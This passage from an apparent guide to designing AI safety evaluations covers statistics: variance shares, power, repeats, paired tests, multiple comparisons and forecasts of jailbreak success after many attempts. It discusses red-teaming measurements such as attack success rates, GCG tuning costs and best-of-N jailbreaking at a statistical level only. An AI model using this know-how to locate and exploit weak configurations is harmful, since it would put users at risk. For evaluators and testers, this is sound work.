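Benchmark choice explained about 33 times as much variance as the scaffold did. An evaluator reading only this table might decide to test every model without a scaffold, which would cut the number of runs by three-quarters. Some of the averages would support that decision, since the pooled safety rate was 75.9% for direct use (no scaffold), 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for multi-agent. However, the rate fell to 68.6% for map-reduce.

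Individual models responded very differently to the same change. On the sycophancy benchmark, switching from direct use to map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. The average effect across all models with sycophancy data was +0.4 points. On the truthfulness benchmark, DeepSeek's best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart.

At least part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test format. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before distributing the subtasks. Gringras restored the options for 200 bias and truthfulness questions per model. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. An evaluator who finds a large interaction in a pilot should therefore read some of the responses before concluding that one model is less safe in that setting.

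Gringras also calculated *G*, which measures how reliably a single combined safety score would separate the models. Because the Gemini data were missing, this analysis covered only five models. *G* was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, and the projection for 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was 0.51. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 0.00 to 0.58, all with intervals that included zero. The interval is wide despite 60,112 runs because those runs mainly make the estimated rate in each cell more precise, while *G* also depends on the variance between models, which is estimated from only five averages. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single combined score to decide whether to deploy a model.

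### How a small share can hide a large effect

The variance shares in that table are small partly because each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If half of all responses are safe, the variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose one configuration gives safe responses 40% of the time and another 60%. Each is 0.1 from the average, so this 20-point effect, if it holds everywhere, explains only 0.1² = 0.01 of that 0.25, or 4%. A 10-point effect explains 1%. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences between questions and from the difficulty of predicting a single yes-or-no outcome from a rate.

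An effect confined to a few cells has an even smaller share. Suppose that 479 cells of the constructed grid have an ASR of 20% and one has 80%. The variance of a single outcome is about 0.161, and the weak cell's share is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{480}\cdot\frac{479}{480}\cdot 0.6^2}{0.161} \approx 0.5\%$$

This is about the same share as the scaffold had in Gringras's study, but an attacker who found that cell would succeed four times as often as in any other cell.

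It helps to set the residual aside and compare the other parts with each other. In Gringras's data, the three-way interaction accounts for about 0.8 points of the residual. If we add it to the table and leave out the main effect of benchmark, which partly reflects the benchmarks' different definitions of safety, the total is 6.7 points. Interactions account for 4.7 of those points, or 70%. The evaluator should also list the largest individual interactions in percentage points, since those could change a conclusion.

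### Rankings that reverse with the settings

An interaction matters most when it changes which model looks safer. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) looked for such reversals among three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. It varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which made 612 cells across five benchmarks.

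For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which the model that usually scored lower scored higher. For each benchmark, the table shows the pair with the most reversals and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Reversals | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
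| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest (over-refusal) | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings, and five of the six using only more conventional settings. Fixing the scoring method sometimes stabilized the ranking. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA only by the probabilities the model gave each answer, the ranking stayed the same in all 12 configurations. On ToxiGen, the same restriction left reversals in 41.7% of configurations.

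The reversal count includes any difference between two scores, however small. Two equally good models would swap places in about half of the configurations, so a figure near 50% could mean that the models are nearly tied. The study also covered only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters and run at reduced numerical precision. Each benchmark contributed one fixed set of about 295 questions, and none tested jailbreaks. Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand, so the percentages do not estimate how often published rankings would reverse, but they show that settings evaluators often leave unreported can change which model scores higher.

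### Language as a factor

The requests must be translated for each added language, which may lead an evaluator to test only in English. Vij and colleagues describe a joint test by government AI institutes that gives some idea of what English-only testing would miss. The institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts per language, covering five kinds of harm. Human readers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, the acceptable rate in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of the rate in English.

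Some combinations of language, model and harm category showed larger gaps. On jailbreaking prompts, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single harm category. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. These results come from a single run per language, and the institutes call them indicative.

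Other studies show gaps of very different sizes:

- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 35 in 375 trials across five other languages. Each of those languages had between 5 and 8, so the test could separate English from the rest as a group but could not rank the rest.
- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested the older Llama-3-8B on about 315 prompts per language. One judge counted 9 unsafe responses in English, 52 in Italian and 129 in Swahili, and a second judge gave similar counts. Korean and Bengali both had fewer than Italian, so a language's rarity did not reliably predict its rate.
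- *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared larger open models on translated prompts. Olmo-32B had an ASR of 25.8% in Albanian and 7.8% in Amharic, while Llama-70B had 4.0% and 9.6%. For Qwen-27B, both rates were below 1%.

To see how language interacts with attacks, an evaluator needs a test that crosses them. Atil and colleagues crossed their six models and ten languages with three prompt types: the plain request, a version rewritten as logical expressions, and an adversarial prompt. They published the rate of unsafe responses in all 180 cells, each based on 200 requests. Applying the variance decomposition to those rates gives:

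| Source | Share of variance between cells |
|---|---|
| Prompt type | 40.3% |
| Model | 26.1% |
| Model × prompt type | 13.3% |
| Model × language | 5.0% |
| Prompt type × language | 4.9% |
| Language | 1.0% |
| Three-way interaction and noise | 9.4% |

Language has almost no main effect. Averaged over models and prompt types, the rates range only from 36% in Spanish to 47% in Turkish. But the three interactions that involve language add up to about 19%, and sampling noise explains less than one point of that.

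The main effect of language is only 1% because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. With plain requests, the six models averaged 7% unsafe responses in English and 32% in Telugu. With logical expressions, they averaged 58% in English and 29% in Telugu. The adversarial prompt succeeded against GPT-4o on 5% of requests in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. An evaluator who dropped language because of its small main effect would miss these differences.

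Language and attack are also sometimes hard to separate. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists attacks that mix languages or respell words in another script. If evaluators include these as attacks, some combinations of attack and language will be meaningless, so they should decide which combinations belong in the grid before running the pilot.

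### Keep, fix or randomise

After the pilot, the evaluator can treat each factor in one of three ways.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep several levels and report them separately | The claim compares the levels, or changing the level could reverse a conclusion | Model, attack, language |
| Fix one level | The claim covers only that level, or the others gave nearly the same results in every comparison that matters | The product's default temperature |
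| Randomise the level for each run | The factor varies in real use and the claim averages over it | Wording of a prompt template |

The evaluator should decide what counts as "nearly the same" before seeing the results. A sensible threshold is the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a 5-point difference between models would affect which one a company releases, a setting that shifts the comparison by 10 points is worth keeping, however small its share of the variance. The evaluator should apply the threshold to interactions as well as main effects. On the data from Atil and colleagues, this rule would keep language as a factor.

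Fixing a factor at one level keeps the grid small, but a test at one temperature only supports a conclusion about that temperature, and extending it to others relies on the pilot. Randomising the factor spreads the runs in each cell over its levels, which keeps the conclusion broader without adding cells. It also makes individual results noisier, and the average can still hide poor results at one level. The evaluator should record the level used in every run to check for this later.

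### How a pilot can mislead

A small pilot can detect only large interactions. In the 1,440-run pilot, each cell has 40 runs. If a cell's ASR is about 20%, its standard error is about 6 points, treating the runs as independent. An interaction between two attacks and two languages on one model combines four such cells, so its 95% margin of error is about 25 points. Finding no clear interaction would not rule out a 20-point interaction. Averaging over the three models narrows the margin, but it also hides any interaction that affects only one of them.

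Variance estimates from small pilots can also come out negative, which is impossible for a true variance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows the usual practice of replacing negative estimates with zero. A reported zero may thus mean that the pilot was too small to measure the effect.

More runs do not help if the pilot leaves out the levels that interact. On GPT-4o, the adversarial prompt succeeded 82% of the time in Bengali, but only 15% in English, 17% in Arabic and 18.5% in Korean. An evaluator who piloted only the last three languages could reasonably have concluded that language hardly mattered, run the main test in English, and missed the Bengali result. Evaluators should pick pilot levels that differ as much as possible, such as languages with different scripts and different amounts of training data.

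A faulty level can also make an unimportant factor look important. In one of Messing's experiments, on a general knowledge test, four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were therefore cut off before they reached an answer. Including the fifth wording and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. Messing left it out because it changed the task as well as the wording.

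Any pilot can miss something, so the evaluator should set aside part of the main budget to check the pilot's conclusions. On the constructed grid, 1,000 runs would allow 20 runs in each of 50 cells, drawn at random from those the evaluator would otherwise skip based on the pilot.

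## Dividing the budget between requests, cells and repeats

After the pilot, the evaluator knows roughly how much results vary between requests, between cells and between repeats, and must decide how to divide the 24,000 runs among them. A run on a new request, a run in a new cell and a repeat of an old run may use the same amount of the budget, but they provide different amounts of information.

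### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two models have true ASRs of 10% and 15%. A small test could easily miss the difference, or rank the safer model as less safe. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means the test finds a difference only 5% of the time when none exists. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with that power.

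If each model gets *n* independent runs, the number needed to tell a rate of *p*₁ from a rate of *p*₂ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 runs per model. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps need many more runs. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 runs per model.

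Many safety tests are smaller than this. Beyer and colleagues' audit of safety evaluations lists 12 commonly used sets of harmful requests. Ten of the sets contain 520 requests or fewer, and the median is 200, which is just enough to tell an ASR of 10% from one of 20% with one run per request. Researchers often use only part of a set, and the audit cites evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. Beyer and colleagues accept that such small tests can still show that a new attack works if its effect is large. Small tests are much less useful for ranking models with similar ASRs.

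Changes in low harm rates are even harder to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model in a test that looks only for improvement, or 4,670 in one that looks for a change in either direction. If the rate starts at 8% instead, half of the suites have enough power. These figures describe the suites' sizes, not their quality, because the harm rates are assumed and two of the suites do not measure compliance with harmful requests.

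### What repeats are worth

The formula for *n* assumes independent runs. Ten runs of one request are not independent, because a request that succeeds once is more likely than average to succeed again. With *n* requests and *m* repeats of each, the variance of a cell's measured ASR is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/m}{n}$$

Here σ²_request is the variance between the requests' true success rates, and σ²_repeat is the average variance between runs of the same request. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both.

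The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}$$

If ρ is 1, each request always succeeds or always fails, and repeats add nothing. If ρ is 0, all requests have the same success rate, and a repeat is as good as a new request. In between, the *nm* runs are worth a smaller number of independent runs, called the effective sample size:

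$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is called the design effect. A full cell of the constructed grid has 100 requests and 10 repeats. If ρ is 0.5, its 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent runs. As *m* grows, the equivalent number approaches *n*/ρ, so no number of repeats would make those 100 requests equivalent to more than 200 independent runs. An evaluator who used separate sets of 100 requests for two models could therefore never reach the 680 independent runs needed to tell 10% from 15%.

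The same calculation shows how to use the 50 runs that each cell gets under an even spread. With an ASR of 10% and ρ at 0.5:

| Requests × repeats | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 25 × 2 | 33 | 5.2 points |
| 10 × 5 | 17 | 7.3 points |
| 5 × 10 | 9 | 9.9 points |

Studies of other tasks suggest that ρ is often higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same item by a language model gave as much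 information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

These correlations may not hold for jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably increase the variation between repeats. Evaluators can estimate ρ for their own attacks from the pilot if it included repeats.

An evaluator who ignores the correlation between repeats will overstate the test's effective sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 13 repeats on each of 36 programming tasks, in which design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. The 468 paired runs per model provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs. The original sample-size calculation had treated all the pairs as independent.

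Published results should also state whether they count requests or runs. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones, so readers cannot work out how often a single response would be harmful.

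### When to repeat a request

Suppose a cell has a fixed number of runs, *N* = *nm*. Substituting *N*/*m* for *n* turns the variance into

$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2_{\text{request}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{N}$$

This gets larger as *m* increases. One run on each of *N* requests is therefore the most precise plan whenever a new request uses no more of the budget than a repeat. Messing found a similar result on a general knowledge test with a fixed budget of model calls. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls where a pilot suggested they would help most.

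New requests can cost more than repeats, because somebody has to write them, translate them and check them. Let *c*_new be the extra cost of adding a request and *c*_run the cost of one run. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats is then

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

If ρ is 0.5, the first fraction is 1. A request that costs as much as nine runs would then justify three repeats.

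Some attacks need a lot of compute for each new request, even when the list of requests is already available. GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier, tunes a separate prompt for every request. Beyer and colleagues put this tuning at 256,000 forward passes (single computations through the model), while generating a 500-token response takes about 500. Tuning a prompt therefore takes about as much compute as generating 512 responses. With ρ at 0.5, the best plan would sample about 23 responses from each tuned prompt, or about 7 if judging a response takes ten times as much compute as generating it. These figures are rough, since some forward passes take more compute than others and the calculation ignores the other steps in tuning.

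The evaluator does not need to find the exact optimum. In the programming data of Zhou and colleagues, running each problem five times would have widened the interval by 1.3% when the best number of runs was 16, and by 9% when it was 1.6.

Some repeats are necessary even when new requests are easy to obtain. Measuring success within ten attempts requires repeated runs of the same request. Estimating ρ does too, but two or three runs per request on part of the data are enough.

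Repeats matter most when the claim covers only the requests in the test. If the 100 requests are the whole population of interest, differences between them add no sampling error, and the variance is σ²_repeat/(*nm*). For a full cell with an ASR of 10% and ρ at 0.5, the standard error is 0.7 points for those 100 requests and 2.2 points for the wider population they represent. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives 0.9 points, which is too large for the first and too small for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

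### Spreading runs over the grid

The choice between more cells and more runs per cell follows the same logic. Suppose the evaluator wants the average ASR over all 480 cells, and the cells' true ASRs have a standard deviation of 20 points. Completing 24 randomly chosen cells would use the whole budget and leave a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, because the other 456 cells could have quite different ASRs. Running every cell 50 times would cut the margin to at most about 0.6 points, the figure given earlier. Neither margin includes the uncertainty from the choice of requests, which affects both plans.

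The even spread gives a good average but weak comparisons between individual cells. If two cells have ASRs near 10%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.09/50), or 6 points. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 17 points. This is an underestimate because it uses the variance at 10% for both cells, and higher rates vary more. Correcting for that raises it to about 22 points.

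Pooling runs across cells makes much smaller differences between models detectable. Each model has 96 cells and 4,800 runs, so if all the runs were independent, the smallest detectable difference between two models would be about 1.7 points. But if the evaluator uses the same 100 requests in every cell, each request appears in 48 of a model's runs. A request that gets through easily under one attack probably gets through more easily under others too. The design effect is therefore 1 + 47ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between runs of the same request in different cells.

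| Correlation across cells | Effective runs per model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 842 | 4.1 points |
| 0.3 | 318 | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 196 | 8.5 points |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a maths test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem made the standard error 1.88 times larger, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. Miller calls the result a clustered standard error. An evaluator can compute it without estimating ρ separately, by averaging all of a model's runs on each request and using the variation between the 100 averages.

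Requests can also resemble each other. Beyer and colleagues describe one set of 1,920 harmful requests as highly repetitive, with about 20 asking how to use cultural studies for some harmful purpose. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such repetition on a maths test built from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

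Qiu then estimated the correlation from a pilot on separate questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The correction did not work for success within 16 attempts, where coverage reached only 76% in the ten-template design. An evaluator who has 1,000 requests and can run 100 should therefore choose those 100 from as many templates and topics as possible.

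### Testing both systems on the same requests

The differences in that table assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. If both models get the same requests, part of the error cancels, because an unusually hard set of requests lowers both ASRs. This is called pairing. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

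The covariance is large when the two models find the same requests easy or hard. Suppose an evaluator compares two models in one full cell each, with ASRs near 10%, ρ at 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 between the models' true success rates on each request. The smallest detectable differences are:

| | 1 run per request | 10 runs per request |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 100 requests | 11.9 points | 8.8 points |
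| The same 100 requests | 9.2 points | 4.6 points |

Repeats are more useful when the comparison is paired, meaning that both sides use the same requests. With separate requests, most of the error left after ten repeats comes from the choice of requests, which repeats cannot reduce. Pairing removes much of that error, and repeats can reduce most of what is left. The test can then detect the 5-point gap with ten repeats, whereas no number of repeats could reveal it with separate requests.

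*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with correct answers. After pairing, the noise between repeats of the same question was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a 164-question programming test, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing or repeats. Pairing or repeats alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang did not study safety tests, where models from different developers may disagree more about which requests to refuse.

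Ignoring pairing can change a conclusion. Beyer and colleagues also compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They estimated from a published chart that o1 answered 232 properly and Claude 222. With an unpaired test, they found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.12). But both models had seen the same prompts. A paired test would give p ≈ 0.002 if o1's 18 failures were all among Claude's 28, and p ≈ 0.18 if the two models never failed on the same prompt. The totals don't show how many failures overlapped, so evaluators should publish the result for every request.

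The evaluator can pair attacks and languages in the same way, translating the same requests into each language. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models, with a single test of whether any of them differ.

### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred results. In the paper's simulations with 100 results, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If every attack fails, the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, as if no attack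 could ever succeed.

They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate *p̂* on *n* runs is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. For 5 successes in 50 runs, the usual interval is 1.7% to 18.3% and the Wilson interval is 4.3% to 21.4%. For no successes in 50, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0% or 100%.

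The Wilson interval assumes independent runs, so it suits a cell with 50 different requests but would be too narrow for one with 5 requests each repeated ten times. Clustered standard errors account for repeats but need a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them had poor coverage in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked well. On the constructed grid, an evaluator could use Wilson intervals for single cells and clustered standard errors for the models' averages, which are based on 100 requests.

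None of these intervals include error from the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political ideology examples, leaving out error from the judge and the prompt wording made the standard errors 53% to 70% smaller.

### Searching hundreds of cells for weak ones

An evaluator who tests many cells will find some that look bad by chance. If all 480 cells had a true ASR of 10%, about 12 of them would show 20% or more in 50 runs. The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the error rate of each. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, which produce about three false alarms.

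One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false alarm in the whole set of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 480 cells is tested at about the 0.01% level. A looser aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 480 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 5% × *k*/480. It finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that cell and all those before it.

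Suppose 40 cells have a true ASR of 30% and the other 440 have 10%. Each cell gets 50 independent runs, and the evaluator tests whether its ASR is above 10%. On average, the results would be roughly:

| Rule | Successes needed in 50 runs | Weak cells found (of 40) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 38 | 11 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 12 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Bonferroni | 15 | 22 | 0.03 |

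Bonferroni misses nearly half of the weak cells. That may be acceptable if the evaluator will publish each flagged cell as a confirmed weakness, but Bonferroni is a poor way to decide where developers should look next. Benjamini–Hochberg finds most of the weak cells, with one or two false alarms.

Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage may be smaller in practice. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested methods for auditing combinations of personal attributes by planting effects in known cells and checking which methods found them. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted cells than Bonferroni, but a much smaller share of the cells it flagged had real effects. The Holm procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni that relaxes the limit slightly after each success, flagged almost the same cells as Bonferroni.

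Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of runs needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. A related correction, Šidák, multiplies it by 2.10. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák when there are fewer than 100 results and the intervals must all be correct at once.

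The evaluator can limit this loss of sensitivity by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Five models give ten pairs, and correcting for ten comparisons makes the smallest detectable difference only about 30% larger. Comparing every cell with every other would give 114,960 pairs. The correction has to count every comparison the evaluator made, not just those in the final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore runs all pairwise comparisons and corrects for all of them before showing the results.

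The safest way to confirm a flagged cell is to run it again. In the example, Benjamini–Hochberg flags about 36 cells, and running each one 50 more times would use 1,800 runs, or 7.5% of the budget. The evaluator should report the ASR from the fresh runs alone. The first 50 runs overstate it on average, because the evaluator picked those cells for their high results.

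## Repeated attempts and the risk they reveal

The previous section treated repeats as a way to reduce noise, but an attacker can also repeat a refused request, perhaps slightly altered, until an attempt works. As in the Llama 2 experiments described earlier, the success rate within *K* attempts can rise quickly or slowly as *K* increases, even from the same one-attempt ASR, depending on how the chance of success varies across requests.

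### Equal ASRs, unequal risk

Two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 harmful requests. On system A, every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt. On system B, ten requests succeed half the time and the other 90 succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Both systems have an ASR of about 5%.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.1% |
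| 100 | 99.4% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18.6% |

An attacker who makes 100 attempts at every request gets about 500 harmful responses from either system. On system A these responses cover nearly all the requests, while on system B almost all of them answer the same ten requests. The developers of system B could remove most of the risk by fixing how it responds to those ten.

Running each request once can't distinguish system A from system B. With ten repeats, about 40 requests would succeed at least once on A and about 10 on B.

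### Measuring success within K attempts

If a request succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, an unbiased estimate of its chance of success within *K* attempts is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

The fraction is the probability that *K* runs picked at random from the *n* all failed. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the measured rate of 20% directly gives an estimate that is too low on average, in this case 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

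The unbiased estimate only works when *K* is no larger than *n*, so ten repeats can measure success within at most ten attempts. The shortcut works for any *K*, but if a request never succeeded in the test, it estimates a 0% chance of success for any number of attempts. A request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of failing 100 times in a row and getting that 0% estimate, even though its true chance of success within 1,000 attempts is 95%.

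These hard requests determine how the average behaves at large *K*. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over requests often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law, *K*⁻ᵇ, because the easy requests soon succeed and the hardest ones make up more and more of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success probabilities across requests also follows one near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with every request succeeding within the available attempts and failures falling faster than any power law.

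### The SABER forecast

An evaluator who can run only 100 attempts per request may want to know the risk at 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating this, called SABER. It assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is small, many requests have success probabilities close to zero.

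The evaluator runs each request *n* times and counts its successes, *k*. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the chance of seeing *k* successes is

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called the Beta-binomial distribution. Software then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The fit allows for the fact that a request with no successes in 100 runs may simply have a low probability.

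Under this assumption, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts is roughly proportional to *N*⁻ᵅ when *N* is large. The evaluator has already measured the share that survive *n* attempts, so the forecast can start from there:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

ASR@*N* is the paper's notation for the share of requests that succeed within *N* attempts. Suppose 60% succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398. About 16% would then still fail, so the forecast is 84%. It would be 80% if α were 0.3 and 87% if α were 0.5.

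Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They ran each request 10,000 times in all 12 combinations to find the true rates, then used 100 runs per request to forecast the rate of success within 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In the worst case, the true rate was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5% and the shortcut predicted 67.0%.

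Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test, and two were too high. The test was also fairly easy in some respects. The true rate was above 98% in five combinations, and the targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were much weaker than today's leading models. The results don't show how well SABER would work on a model that resists most requests even after 1,000 attempts.

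Using SABER also changes how best to divide runs between requests and repeats. One run per request is usually best for estimating an ASR, but it gives no information about α. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 runs, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten runs on each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, 80 requests with ten runs each gave an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for 159 requests with five runs each and 3.46 for 40 requests with 20 runs each.

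### How much the forecast depends on its assumptions

A measurement of 60% within 100 attempts is compatible with very different results at 1,000 attempts. The following figures are for the worked example under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the requests | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Those that survived 100 attempts can never succeed | 60% |
| 30% can never succeed, and the rest follow SABER with α = 0.4 | 66% |
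| All follow SABER with α = 0.4 | 84% |
| As above, but failures also shrink by a further 0.2% per attempt | 97% |
| All have the same chance of success | 99.99% |

Some requests may be impossible, for example if a filter blocks a keyword every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension where a fraction π of the requests never succeed, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. But 100 runs can hardly distinguish an impossible request from one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, since the latter also fails all 100 runs about 90% of the time. In their checks, the Beta distribution fitted the counts in nine of the 12 combinations, with one borderline case and two clear failures. Even a good fit provides little information about requests too hard to succeed during the test.

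Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. One run per request reveals only the average success probability. Two runs also reveal how much the probabilities vary, and each further run reveals one more feature of their distribution. Testing more requests measures these features more precisely but doesn't reveal new ones. With *n* runs per request, an evaluator therefore usually can't determine the exact success rate for more than *n* attempts, however many requests they test.

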